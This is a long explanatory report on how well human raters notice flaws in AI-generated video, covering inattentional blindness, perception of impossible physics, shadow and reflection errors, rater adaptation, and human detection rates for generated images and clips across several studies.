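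Suppose a rater must score only prompt adherence, and the prompt asks for a waiter in a red apron pouring coffee into a blue mug beside a rainy window. The rater looks for the apron, the coffee, the mug and the rain. If the waiter has six fingers, the extra one is near where the rater is looking. A customer walking through a closed glass door is far from that spot and resembles nothing the rater is checking for. The rater may well give full marks, which is the right score for prompt adherence but isn't evidence that the clip has no flaws. Eye tracking on generated video can show where raters look, but not whether they noticed what was there.

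None of these experiments tested raters of generated video, who may miss less than the participants did. Researchers can surprise each participant only once, because anyone who has seen one gorilla starts looking for others. A rater who has watched two hundred clips already knows that generators make mistakes. But as with continuity errors, a general warning helps much less than knowing what to look for. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients, while two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion missed them in an average of 4.5 patients.

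### People who say no and then answer correctly

Most of these experiments counted misses by asking people whether they had noticed anything. Nartker and colleagues suspected that some people who answered "no" had seen something. Across five experiments with more than 25,000 people, they also asked everyone about the extra object's features, including those who denied noticing it. In three of the experiments, they showed some people no extra object, which gave them a false alarm rate.

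In Experiment 1, a cross appeared for a fifth of a second and people judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with the cross, near the left or right edge. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told everyone that there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had said they noticed nothing unusual, 63.6% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

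Each person gets only one surprise trial, so the researchers pooled the answers as if a single observer had given them all. They treated "left" answers as hits when the line was on the left and as false alarms when it was on the right. After a small statistical adjustment, the rates were 72.6% and 45.5%. Choosing between two places is easier than judging one, so the formula divides by the square root of 2:

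d′ = [z(0.726) − z(0.455)] / √2 ≈ 0.51

The 95% confidence interval is 0.16 to 0.85, so the group had some information about the line, anywhere from a little to a fair amount.

This result could mean that a few people knew the side and the rest guessed, in which case the correction for guessing gives (0.636 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 27% who knew. It could also mean that nearly everyone had a faint impression that slightly improved their guess. Nartker and colleagues prefer to think of awareness as a matter of degree, which fits the second reading, but pooled answers can't show which reading is right. Experiment 3 does rule out the idea that the effect came only from hesitant people. In that experiment, the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing still beat chance (d′ = 0.34, equivalent to choosing the correct side about 60% of the time).

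Experiment 2 asked about colour instead of position, and 58.5% of those who denied noticing the line answered correctly. Participants as a whole answered cautiously (c = 0.31). They were at least as cautious in Experiments 4 and 5 (c = 0.85 and 0.45), even though those experiments used moving shapes that stayed on screen for 5 seconds.

In the moving displays, which are the closest to video, people who denied noticing the unexpected object knew almost nothing about it. In Experiment 5, people followed white squares while an orange or green shape crossed the screen. Those who denied noticing it had a d′ of 0.12 for its colour, 0.23 for its shape and 0.03 for its side, the last no better than chance. Someone with no bias towards either answer would be right about 52% of the time for colour and 55% for shape. Experiment 4 gave a much higher figure for colour, but the researchers think biased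 guessing inflated it. The experiments therefore support a large effect of people reporting unexpected things too cautiously, but those who deny seeing a moving object can describe its colour and shape only slightly better than chance.

That helps explain an apparent conflict with the gorilla experiment. Simons and Chabris asked four increasingly direct questions, ending with whether the viewer had seen a gorilla or a woman with an umbrella, and none of the 88 people who had missed the intruder remembered it at the end. Nartker and colleagues object that these were all yes-or-no questions, and that people are reluctant to take back an earlier "no". The objection is fair, and a group of 88 is also too small to reveal an advantage of a few percentage points.

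Simons and Chabris cite evidence from the umbrella film against the idea that viewers see the intruder and forget it before anyone asks. When researchers stopped the film with the woman still on screen, only 7% of viewers reported her, compared with 35% when it ran to the end. If forgetting were the cause, asking sooner should have helped. The correct answers in Nartker and colleagues' experiments may have come from unconscious processing, which the researchers think less likely but don't claim to have excluded. An evaluator can leave this question open, because a correct answer is equally useful whether or not the rater was aware of the reason for it.

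### What the edge of vision keeps

Many psychologists have taken inattentional blindness to show that awareness requires attention. In the classic version of this view, the visual system registers simple features such as colour and motion everywhere but recognises objects only where attention selects them. Simons and Chabris interpret their gorilla experiment this way. The view explains the misses well, but it explains less well why people can take in the gist of a whole street at a glance.

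We see fine detail only at the centre of gaze. Further out, according to Rosenholtz, the visual system divides the scene into patches that grow with distance from the centre, and stores statistics about each patch, possibly as many as a thousand, instead of an exact picture. The statistics record, for instance, whether horizontal edges tend to occur near vertical ones, but not exactly where each edge is. To show what information survives, her group generates scrambled images that have the same statistics as an original photograph. In one image of a street scene, it is still clear that people are waiting at a bus stop, but the street sign is illegible and the vehicles are hard to count.

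Her group also tested the idea on pairs of photographs from change blindness experiments. The observers knew what the change was and where it would be, and had to detect it while looking some distance away. The changes that had taken longest to find in the usual flicker test were also the ones that people had to look closest to. These observers were presumably already attending to the right place, so attention could not make up for the distance, and they had to move their eyes to recover the lost detail.

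Rosenholtz concedes that this cannot explain inattentional blindness by itself, because what people know about the task affects what they notice even when their eyes stay still. She adds a second limit, on the complexity of the decisions the visual system can make at one time. For example, tracking 4 moving dots among 9 means telling the right set of four from 125 other possible sets, and doing two yes-or-no tasks together means sorting scenes into four classes instead of two. In her view, people perceive only what answers some question they are asking, consciously or not, and a viewer who is busy counting passes has little capacity left to ask "is there anyone else here?". This part of the theory is less precise. She says the exact nature of the limit is unclear, and without a way to measure complexity in advance, it is hard to predict which pairs of tasks will interfere.

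The two accounts differ on what a rater can recognise while looking at the waiter but also attending to the background. On the classic view, attention should make the customer and the glass door recognisable. On Rosenholtz's view, the rater could probably tell that someone is moving there, but perhaps not whether the door is open, and more attention would not help.

Nartker and colleagues' results count against the strict view that people are unaware of anything they don't attend to, and fit Rosenholtz's view better. Nartker and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that people store unattended objects only as part of a statistical summary, but they did not test this. A defender of the strict view can still argue that the extra object received some attention.

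### Which misses a better question can recover

If a rater saw the flaw but didn't report it, like the invented Rater A, a change of instruction or a forced choice can recover it with little effort. Sometimes a specific question is enough. Simons and Chabris describe an experiment in which a woman carrying a basketball asked passers-by for directions, and a crowd walked between them and took the ball away. Few people mentioned that it was gone. When the researchers asked about a basketball, most of those who hadn't mentioned it remembered it and could describe its unusual colouring. They had attended to the woman before the ball vanished, so they remembered the ball and had only failed to compare that memory with what they saw afterwards.

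Faint impressions are harder to use. If people who deny noticing something are right 63.6% of the time and answer independently, a majority vote of about 35 of them would be right 95% of the time. For the shape of a moving object, where accuracy is 55%, it would take about 270 people. Few evaluations can recruit that many raters per clip, and raters who all look at the same spot don't meet the assumption of independence.

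A more basic obstacle is that an evaluator who knows enough to ask "did the customer open the door?" has already found the flaw. Nartker and colleagues could ask which side the line was on because they had put it there. Pointed questions are therefore most useful for kinds of error that developers already know about, or for test clips with planted flaws. For unknown flaws, the question has to be general, such as which half of the picture looked less natural. These experiments did not test whether people can answer such a question about something they missed.

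If the detail stayed at the edge of the rater's vision, no question will recover it, however well worded. But the evaluator can replay a clip, unlike a traffic stop. Replaying it with the same instructions may not help much, because the rater will probably look at the waiter again, so the evaluator has to give the rater a reason to look at the door.

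## Which violations of physics and optics can people see?

People usually notice when objects vanish, appear from nowhere or pass through each other, as long as they are watching the right place. A rater who is looking at the glass door when the customer passes through it will probably see that something is wrong. People are much worse at judging whether a ball bounces at the right angle or a shadow points the right way. Most of the experiments below used animations or computer-rendered scenes, because a researcher who builds a scene knows exactly how large each error in it is.

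### Objects that vanish, appear or pass through each other

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested people and AI models on 1,416 clips of about ten seconds each, made with a game engine. The clips cover four principles that people grasp from early childhood: objects continue to exist when out of sight (permanence), keep their shape (immutability), move along unbroken paths (continuity) and do not pass through each other (solidity). Each scene comes in four versions. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it and either changes course or rolls straight on. The ball should change course only when there is a brick, so neither outcome looks suspicious in itself. In every scene, an obstacle or a camera movement hides the objects for a while.

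Three people rated the plausibility of each clip, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Principle | Fixed camera | Moving camera |
|---|---|---|
| Permanence | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Immutability | 97.1 | 90.4 |
| Continuity | 99.0 | 94.4 |
| Solidity | 96.2 | 95.2 |

Overall, the majority was right for 96.4% of these clips, and for 92.4% of a further set with moving cameras and distracting objects. If each of three raters is right with probability p and they err independently, the majority is right with probability p²(3 − 2p). Under that assumption, a single rater would be right for about 89% and 83% of the clips, respectively.

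People did worse on the benchmark's predecessor, *IntPhys* (2018), although its scenes were plainer. Its 540 online participants each rated 40 clips in about seven minutes, for one dollar. When objects wrongly appeared or vanished, the error rate was 18% in the open and 30% behind a screen. When an object's path was discontinuous, the error rate was 28% in the open and 47% behind a screen, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Haste and the use of single ratings instead of majorities may each explain part of the gap between the benchmarks. When an object disappeared behind one screen and returned behind another, some people also seem to have missed the disappearance because they compared only the number of objects at the start and the end.

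These results can be reconciled with the change blindness experiments, in which many viewers missed the replacement of a film's only actor. The participants here had to judge the plausibility of every clip, and they had only a few objects to follow. Many of the errors also changed the number or position of objects, but the mug that turns green behind a sleeve changes neither. The closest counterpart to the mug in *IntPhys 2* is a violation of immutability, which people judged least accurately when the camera moved.

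### What an impossible event does in the brain

An impossible event may not produce a signal that draws the eye, as the flicker does when a lamp vanishes from a still picture. In *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024) scanned 17 adults and then another 32 while they watched animations modelled on experiments with infants. In some animations, solid objects passed through each other or vanished. The primary visual cortex, which handles basic features such as edges and contrast, responded no more strongly to these events than to similar possible ones. An area specialised for motion, which the researchers examined in the larger group, also showed no stronger response.

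The left supramarginal gyrus, a region involved in physical prediction, did respond more to impossible physical events, but not when a character merely acted oddly, such as by taking a needless detour. Regions that support deliberate attention responded more to both kinds of surprise. This suggests that a viewer has to interpret an event as impossible before it attracts extra attention. But the participants had little to do except watch, so the scans do not show whether an impossible event would attract the attention of a rater busy checking a prompt.

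People may register a violation of physics even when they aren't asked about physics. Balaban, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Electrophysiology Reveals That Intuitive Physics Guides Visual Tracking and Working Memory*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 16 people whose only task was to remember the shapes and colours of objects. The objects crossed a stage and passed behind a screen for 625 milliseconds. Sometimes one object went behind the screen and two came out, or two went behind it and one came out. The researchers measured a signal that grows with the number of objects a person is holding in mind. The signal dipped about a quarter of a second after the extra object appeared or the missing one should have appeared. In earlier research, such a dip meant that the brain had lost the link between a remembered object and the one in view, and had to start again.

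With another 16 people, the researchers added a visible hole in the floor behind the screen and explained that objects could fall into it or climb out. The visible movements at the critical moment were the same as before, but these participants tracked normally. The groups were small, and the dips only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05 for the extra object and p = 0.03 for the missing one). Even the ordinary clips in the first experiment showed hints of a dip. If the finding holds, a violation in a generated scene should be less jarring when the scene offers a possible explanation, such as a doorway near the pillar where a customer disappears.

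### How wrong a collision can be

A ball can leave a collision two degrees off course or forty, so researchers measure how large an error people will accept. The acceptance threshold is the size of a distortion that observers judge natural half the time. *Evaluating the visual fidelity of physically based animations* (O'Sullivan, Dingliana and colleagues, 2003) measured this threshold for collisions between two objects. Games and other real-time simulations have to simplify their physics to run fast enough, and the researchers wanted to predict which simplifications viewers would accept.

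The experiment used a staircase method to estimate the threshold at which observers notice a distortion. Suppose the distortion is a pause between the moment one ball hits another and the moment the second ball moves. An ascending staircase starts with no pause. The computer lengthens the pause for the next trial whenever the observer calls the collision natural, and shortens it whenever they call it distorted. The pause therefore grows until the observer's answers begin to vary, then moves up and down. The staircase ends when the observer has changed their answer eight times, and the average pause at the last four turning points estimates the threshold. A descending staircase starts with an obvious pause and works downwards. The computer mixes trials from several staircases so that observers cannot predict the next one.

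The observers, 14 or 15 in each block of experiments, watched a grey sphere roll in from the right and strike a stationary one. The researchers told them to imagine the event in outer space, with no gravity or friction, and to assume the spheres had equal mass. On average, they accepted a pause of 60 milliseconds, about one and a half frames of a film at 24 frames a second. They accepted spheres that left the collision too fast more readily than spheres that left too slowly, though the evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.05). The same preference was much clearer for spin (p < 0.0001).

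Observers tolerated far larger errors in the striking ball's direction than in the struck ball's. O'Sullivan and colleagues assume that people watch the struck ball and treat the other as a distraction, but they did not track anyone's eyes. Observers also preferred the struck ball to veer too far from the striking ball's original path rather than too little. Kaiser and Proffitt, who had run similar experiments in 1987, attributed this preference to an expectation that things fall, because the struck ball in their displays always veered downwards. O'Sullivan and colleagues also had the ball struck from below, and observers then preferred it to veer too far upwards, so that expectation cannot explain the preference.

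People may accept some errors because the motion could be correct in a slightly different world. If a sphere hits an L-shaped block and the block spins too fast, the spin would be right if the block were less dense. The researchers had told observers to assume equal density, but nothing on the screen confirmed it. By contrast, no choice of masses would make their distorted collisions between two spheres correct. Thresholds were higher for spin than for straight-line speed, and observers complained most that spin was hard to judge.

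### From a threshold to a probability

A threshold describes only the error that passes half the time. To predict how often other errors would pass, O'Sullivan and colleagues assumed that acceptance falls away along half of a bell curve:

p(x) = e^(−x² / 2δ²)

Here x is the size of the error, p(x) is the chance that a viewer accepts it as natural, and δ sets the width of the curve. At the acceptance threshold, X50, the chance must be one half, which gives δ = X50 / √(ln 4). Putting this back into the formula gives

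p(x) = 2^(−(x / X50)²)

With a threshold of 60 milliseconds, a 30-millisecond pause passes as natural about 84% of the time (2^(−0.25) ≈ 0.84), and a 120-millisecond pause about 6% of the time (2^(−4) ≈ 0.06). At 24 frames a second, a one-frame pause would pass about 72% of the time and a two-frame pause about 26%. For errors that people judge differently in each direction, such as speeding up and slowing down, the researchers used a separate width for each direction.

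Only the halfway point of each curve comes from data. The formula gives a perfect collision a 100% chance of acceptance, so it does not account for false alarms. A threshold, like a hit rate, depends on the observer's caution as well as their sensitivity. The observers were watching one collision at a time for this sort of error, so a rater judging a whole clip would probably accept larger errors.

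The researchers applied the formula to two animations in which they had secretly steered bouncing balls towards chosen spots. The average chance that a viewer would accept a bounce angle was almost the same in both, at 89% and 88%. But the worst bounce had a 2% chance of being accepted in one animation and a 35% chance in the other. Good bounces will not reassure a viewer who spots an absurd one, so averaging over events can make a badly flawed clip look sound.

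The threshold also depends on where the viewer is looking. In the earlier paper *Collisions and Perception*, O'Sullivan and Dingliana had 20 people stare at a red sphere while two green spheres elsewhere on the screen moved towards each other and then apart. Sometimes the green spheres turned back before they touched, leaving a gap of 4 or 8 millimetres. People detected fewer gaps the further the collision was from the red sphere, and accuracy fell faster for the smaller gap. Extra moving balls that looked like the colliding ones also made gaps harder to notice. A generated scene of a crowd or scattering snooker balls would present both difficulties.

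Experiments with simple displays can underestimate how much error people accept in a realistic scene. Reitsma and O'Sullivan (2009) found that people tolerated significantly larger errors of some types in a realistic snooker scene than in the abstract displays of earlier experiments. Tolerance did not rise in realistic but more neutral settings, so realism alone was not the cause. One possible reason is that people know snooker balls can carry spin, which would explain an odd rebound. Some collisions also had sound, but what people saw affected their judgements much more than what they heard.

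### Bouncing balls and jumping people

People judge gravity more strictly when they watch a person jump than when they watch a ball bounce. A bouncing ball still tends to look natural when gravity is only about 60% of the Earth's, which makes the ball take 29% longer to fall from a given height. NTT's *Escape from the Uncanny Valley* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at the Japanese telecommunications company changed the height and duration of recorded jumps. Participants rated a jump as natural only when its path came close to what the Earth's gravity would produce.

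The jump did not have to be one that a person could perform. Ignoring air resistance, the height h of a jump and the time T spent in the air obey

h = gT² / 8

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On Earth, a jump of half a metre lasts about 0.64 seconds and one of 0.8 metres about 0.81 seconds. With 60% of the Earth's gravity, the half-metre jump would last about 0.82 seconds. By NTT's account, viewers should object to the slow half-metre jump, but they may accept the 0.8-metre jump even from someone who could never jump that high. So they seem to check whether height and duration fit each other more carefully than whether the jumper has the strength.

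The researchers built a model of this check that uses the take-off speed to predict the rest of the jump under the Earth's gravity, then measures the mismatch with the video. The model's output correlated with people's ratings at −0.89, presumably negative because a larger mismatch makes a jump look less natural. The model fitted the ratings less well when the researchers gave it a different gravity. This supports the idea that people have a fairly accurate sense of gravity for human jumps and a looser one for balls, although experience with rubber balls of varying bounciness might also make viewers lenient about balls.

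In *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, Reitsma and Pollard (2003) added errors to recorded jumps and measured how well people detected them. People detected errors in horizontal speed more easily than errors in vertical speed, and added acceleration more easily than added deceleration. But in the collision experiments, people objected less to extra speed than to lost speed. These results don't contradict each other, because the distortions were different, but no general rule such as "too fast looks better than too slow" covers both. Evaluators who need to know whether raters will notice an error have to test that type of movement.

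### Shadows, reflections and perspective

People can miss lighting errors that are large by any objective measure. Suppose a photograph shows a sunny street with several lampposts. Anyone can use a ruler to draw a line from the tip of each lamppost's shadow through the top of the lamppost. Light travels in straight lines, so in the real street each of these lines leads to the sun, and in the photograph they all meet at one point. If a forger has pasted in a lamppost from a picture taken at another time of day, its line will miss that point.

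Mirrors allow a similar test. A line from any point on an object to the same point on its reflection meets a flat mirror at a right angle, so all these lines are parallel in the real scene and must converge on a single point in the picture, as railway tracks do. Parallel edges in the scene, such as those of paving stones or rows of windows, must also converge on one point, which gives another check. These tests are simple with a ruler but hard by eye, because the viewer has to match each object with the right part of its shadow or reflection, then extend several lines at once, often to a point far outside the picture.

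People do not seem to check the consistency of shadows, reflections and perspective unaided. Farid and Bravo (2010), in *Image forensic analyses that elude the human visual system*, showed people rendered scenes of simple shapes. People identified the faulty scenes almost perfectly when shadows ran in opposite directions, but did little better than chance when the shadows came from two lights on the same side of the room. They were also poor at detecting inconsistent reflections and distorted perspective.

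Ostrovsky, Cavanagh and Sinha (2005) found a similar weakness in how people judge the shading on objects. An object lit from the wrong side stands out among identical objects in a regular arrangement. When the objects face different ways, it is very hard to find, both in artificial displays and in altered photographs. The researchers concluded that the visual system estimates the direction of light in each part of a scene without checking that the estimates agree.

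It is useful for the visual system to ignore much of this information, because discounting shadows helps people recognise an object, such as a chair, at both noon and dusk. Ehinger, Allen and Wolfe (2016) found that people took longer to notice changes to shadows than changes to objects, even when a shadow change altered the meaning of the scene.

A later series of online experiments tested whether people do better when they know exactly what to judge. In one, 102 people looked at rendered city scenes for as long as they liked. They were told that a single light source lit each scene, and a marker showed which lamppost to check. They accepted 75% of the correct shadows but caught only 46% of the wrong ones, a Youden's J of 0.21. They also leaned towards accepting shadows (c = 0.29). When other participants could turn the shadow themselves, they placed it within 10 degrees of the correct direction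 only about half the time.

Results for reflections varied more. When a reflection was out of line by about 1 degree, people judged 50% of scenes correctly, the same as guessing. Accuracy rose to 62% with an error of about 2.4 degrees and 73% with one of about 3.5 degrees. In these two easier versions, the researchers had also moved the meeting point of the lines closer to the picture, so the larger error was not the only thing that helped. But the two versions differed from each other only in the size of the error, and people did better when it was larger.

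So telling people where to look helps little if they don't know how to check. The participants were told which things should agree but weren't taught to draw the lines, so the experiments do not show whether training would help. The experiments also used still pictures. A generated video gives the rater more views of a shadow but much less time to study each one, and these results can't show which matters more.

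### Rules of thumb or a noisy simulation

Psychologists disagree about why people accept some physical errors and reject others. Vicovaro (2023) reviews the dispute in *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*. On one view, people rely on rules of thumb that they learned from experience but that don't hold in general. For example, many people expect a moving object to slow down as if it were using up a store of force. That is a reasonable guess where there is friction, but it contradicts Newton's laws, under which an object keeps its speed unless a force acts on it.

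On the other view, the mind contains something like the physics engine of a video game. It applies the right laws of physics, but to imprecise information about where things are and how fast they are moving. It may also take shortcuts, such as leaving out some of the objects. Models based on this idea have matched people's judgements about whether towers of blocks will fall, how liquids flow and how objects collide. Supporters of this view argue that the famous mistakes come from abstract puzzles on paper, and that people do well when they see realistic events in motion.

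Vicovaro finds some support for this. People predict the path of water leaving a curved hose better than the path of a ball leaving a curved tube, although the physics is the same. In one experiment, people watching videos chose steadily accelerating falls as more natural, even when they believed that objects fall at a constant speed.

But realism does not remove every error. When researchers asked people where a ball would land if someone dropped it while moving in a straight line, about half said it would fall straight down. The ball actually keeps moving forwards as it falls. The researchers then asked people to drop a ball on a target while walking, and about half let go directly above the target and missed. In another experiment, people watched videos of a moving carrier releasing an object, and about half reported that it fell straight down even though they had just seen it curve. Vicovaro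 attributes many such mistakes to people applying their experience with objects to situations where it does not hold.

The two views have different consequences for evaluation. If raters' errors are mostly noise, they scatter around the right answer, and a panel will do better than one person. If raters share a wrong rule, they err in the same direction, and a larger panel will choose the wrong answer more consistently. The psychologist Paolo Bozzi found that a pendulum looks most natural when it swings more slowly than a real one of the same length, and a later study partly supported this. Given a choice between a correct pendulum and a slow one, a panel with this bias would tend to reward the error by choosing the slow one, which is worse than overlooking it.

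Neither view explains everything. The preference for extra speed after a collision looks like a shared bias, though supporters of the simulation view can attribute it to how noise affects perceived speed. NTT's results for jumps suggest accurate knowledge of gravity, but its results for balls do not. People may well have good internal models of some events and poor rules for others. If so, evaluators cannot assume that averaging raters' physical judgements will correct their errors until they have compared those judgements with a known right answer.

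### Viewers who get used to impossible events

Both views assume that people bring fairly stable expectations to a video. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, tested how easily those expectations change. In six of their experiments, adults and children aged four to six watched clips of objects. Some groups saw normal or incomplete events, while 78 adults and 36 children saw outcomes that broke basic principles. For example, a ball rolled behind a screen that hid two walls, and when the screen lifted, the ball lay beyond the first wall. In other clips, an object lowered behind one screen appeared behind another, or a car started moving before anything had touched it.

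After four or six examples of each violation, participants mostly predicted further violations, although the children's answers were less consistent. Participants who had seen normal events, or no outcomes at all, mostly expected objects to obey the usual principles. Six examples had no more effect than four. People applied the new rule to different objects and barriers, but less readily to a different type of event. In parallel experiments, people also changed their expectations about how characters pursue goals.

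When asked for explanations, about a third of the participants accepted that the objects had done something impossible. Fewer than half explained it away, for instance by suggesting a hole in the wall or a secret passage. A few adults said that someone had edited the video. Adults who accepted the impossible outcome were more likely to predict that it would happen again than those who explained it away.

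People normally interpret shading as if light came from above, but this assumption can change too. Liu and Xu cite an experiment in which adults felt objects whose shapes implied a light source 30 degrees away from where they would have assumed it was. The adults quickly adopted the new direction and then used it in a different task.

Current generators still make physical errors, so a rater who watches generated clips all day sees far more than six impossible events. These experiments suggest, but do not show, that such a rater might come to accept a hand passing through a table as normal for this sort of video and stop reporting it. Someone who predicts that a ball will pass through a wall can still notice when it does, and a rater who expects an error may even spot it faster. The participants also saw the same violation repeatedly, so they could learn a rule, whereas a generator's mistakes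 are much less regular.

Liu and Xu themselves offer a more modest interpretation. People may know that films and games have their own rules, and may learn the rules of a particular screen without changing their beliefs about real objects. A rater who had done this could still answer correctly when asked whether an event could happen in a real street, but might give the clip a high score if the form asked only whether it looked good or made sense.

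Brain studies give mixed evidence on whether the reaction itself fades with repetition. Balaban and colleagues cite earlier research in which the dip in the memory signal persisted after dozens of exposures, even when people knew what was coming. Liu, Lydic and colleagues limited their main analysis to the early part of the scanning session after checking whether the response to surprising events declined with repetition. An evaluator could test raters by placing comparable flawed and sound clips at the start and end of a long session. Comparing hit rates and false alarm rates would show whether raters had become less sensitive to flaws or more reluctant to report them.

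## How well do people do on current generated images and video?

In most laboratory studies of impossible events, researchers build the errors themselves, but generators often make several errors in one clip, and nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers have mostly asked people whether generated clips are real (authenticity) and whether the events in them could happen (plausibility).

### Real or generated?

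Generated images have become harder to spot as the models have improved. US adults spotted pictures from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but pictures from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, according to Das's analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*.

In other studies of images, people were right between 54% and 83% of the time. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025) describes research in which people judged about 83% of images correctly. A study published by Microsoft, *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, covers about 287,000 judgements by over 12,500 players of an online quiz, who were right 62% of the time. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people were right 54% of the time, but the researchers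 had deliberately chosen 120 difficult cases.

These percentages therefore depend on who chose the pictures as well as on who looked at them. Video studies have the same problem. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) first tested 58 real and generated clips on 100 people to estimate how hard each clip was to classify, then chose the final 42 partly from those estimates.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested people on five-second clips of one person speaking to a webcam, at a podium or in a studio. Seven generators made DF26's synthetic clips from written descriptions of real videos, and three also made clips from the real videos' first frames. An estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, completed 232 sessions. In each session they judged 30 silent clips, half of them fake, and could replay each clip up to ten times. A third of the clips came from DF26. The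 rest came from two older collections, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2, made up largely of videos in which software has swapped or animated a face.

The participants flagged 52.6% of the DF26 fakes and 24.0% of the real DF26 clips. Someone who was guessing would flag both equally often, so the participants could tell many fakes from real clips. Shykula and colleagues call 52.6% barely above chance, and subtitle their paper "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", but they are comparing 52.6% with 50% when they should compare it with 24.0%. The difference between 52.6% and 24.0% gives a Youden's J of 0.29, and the overall accuracy is about 64%. The participants did much better on the older collections, where they flagged 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes and J was 0.50 and 0.43.

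The mixture of clips may also have lowered the DF26 score. Most participants called about half the clips real, although nobody had told them the proportion. Someone who expects about 15 fakes and finds several obvious ones in the older material may call the other clips real when unsure.

Detection rates differed widely between generators. Participants caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and 75.2% from Wan 2.6, about the same as for the older collections, but only 47.5% from Veo 3.1. They did worst on clips that LTX 2.3 had made from a real first frame, flagging 27 of 107 (25.2%) as generated, almost exactly the rate at which they flagged real footage.

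Automated detectors did much better on those LTX clips. Three of them gave a generated clip a higher score than a real one about 80% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As Shykula and colleagues point out, the detectors must have used traces that people could not see. These traces need not be flaws, because a faint regularity in the pixels can reveal that a clip is generated even if nothing in the scene is wrong.

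Shykula and colleagues also list each generator's rating on a public leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two clips. Grok Imagine 1.0 had the highest rating of the seven, yet participants caught its clips most often. HunyuanVideo 1.5 had the lowest rating, and among clips made from text alone, participants caught its clips least often (42.7%). The rank correlation between the seven generators' ratings and the share of their text-made clips caught is 0.68, so the generators that voters preferred were, if anything, easier to catch. Seven generators are too few to establish a trend, and leaderboard prompts cover much more than people talking. Still, a generator that wins preference votes is not necessarily the best at making clips that pass for real.

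Studies disagree about whether clips from open-source or closed-source generators are harder to detect. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, used nine generators to continue real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies from its first frame. Reviewers flagged 60.3% of the generated clips and 22.8% of the real ones as generated, and 633 generated clips fooled all five reviewers. They caught 68.6% of clips from open-source generators and 52.9% from closed-source ones. In DF26, participants caught more of the clips from closed-source generators, about 65% compared with 41% from open-source ones.

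Studies also conflict on whether starting from an image makes generated video easier to catch. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) asked 87 people to judge 18 real and 18 generated clips, and they were right 60% of the time. Participants caught 79% of the clips animated from a still image and 43% of those made from text alone. In DF26, a starting image made clips from LTX and Wan harder to catch. Sarfraz and colleagues had only six clips for each method, so one or two unusually bad clips could have caused much of the difference.

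The studies agree more on which subjects are easier to judge. Microsoft's quiz players did best on portraits and struggled with natural and urban landscapes, and participants in *Synthetic Realities* often mistook nature footage for AI-generated video. Human faces and bodies may be easier to judge because people know them well, though the DF26 results show that people can still score poorly on a familiar subject.

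### Runway's pass mark

In January 2026 the video company Runway published *The Turing Reel*, a test of its own generator, Gen-4.5. It reports that over 90% of participants could not reliably distinguish the generator's output from real video. Each of 1,043 people watched 20 five-second clips, ten real and ten generated from the first frame of a real clip. Runway generated each clip once and did not discard bad results.

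The participants were right 57.1% of the time. They flagged 56.1% of the generated clips and 42.0% of the real ones, which gives a J of only 0.14. Runway is therefore justified in saying people did badly. The 90% figure is much less informative because it depends on where Runway set the pass mark.

Runway counted people as able to tell the difference only if they got at least 15 of 20 clips right. It chose 15 because a guesser would reach that score less than 5% of the time. For a person whose true accuracy is p, the chance of passing is

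P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 15 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right. The table compares this with a hypothetical test of 100 clips, in which the same 5% rule would set the pass mark at 59.

| True accuracy | Chance of passing with 20 clips | Chance of passing with 100 clips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2% | 4% |
| 57.1% | 8% | 39% |
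| 65% | 25% | 91% |
| 75% | 62% | over 99% |

Passing a short test like Runway's can show that someone is able to tell real from generated clips, but failing it is poor evidence that they can't. Someone who is right 65% of the time has some ability, yet would fail Runway's test three times out of four. If each of the 1,043 participants had a 57.1% chance of judging any clip correctly, about 83 would have passed, and 99 actually did. With 100 clips, the headline would have been roughly "60% could not reliably tell", even though the same people were no better at the task.

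Accuracy also varied by subject, from 58–65% for clips of people to 45–47% for animals and architecture. Runway concludes that generated content in some categories is more convincing than reality. That may be true of these clips, but a few odd-looking real clips would also lower accuracy.

### Impossible events in generated clips

The most detailed evidence on plausibility comes from Zhang and colleagues. They collected 1,734 third-person videos of clear physical processes, such as collisions and melting, and 752 first-person videos of people working in kitchens. They gave a caption and the first frame of each video to five generators: Kling 2.5, Wan 2.2, Hailuo 2.3, Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 Fast. Newer versions of Kling and Wan have come out since.

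To test ordinary viewers, Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,500 of the source videos and kept the 1,121 whose generated versions contained clear physical glitches. Sixteen people without special training watched equal numbers of generated and real clips, mixed together, and judged whether each looked physically realistic. The researchers removed the sound, trimmed the clips to between four and eight seconds, and cut the first 20 frames, which might have shown which clips were generated. No viewer saw both the real and the generated version of a scene. The study collected over 12,000 judgements, roughly 750 per person, but the 16 viewers may not be typical.

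Across the five generators, J ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for third-person clips and from 0.48 to 0.62 for first-person clips. Kling 2.5 had the lowest J for both viewpoints, so its glitches were the hardest to see. Zhang and colleagues conclude that untrained people reliably detect physical inconsistencies.

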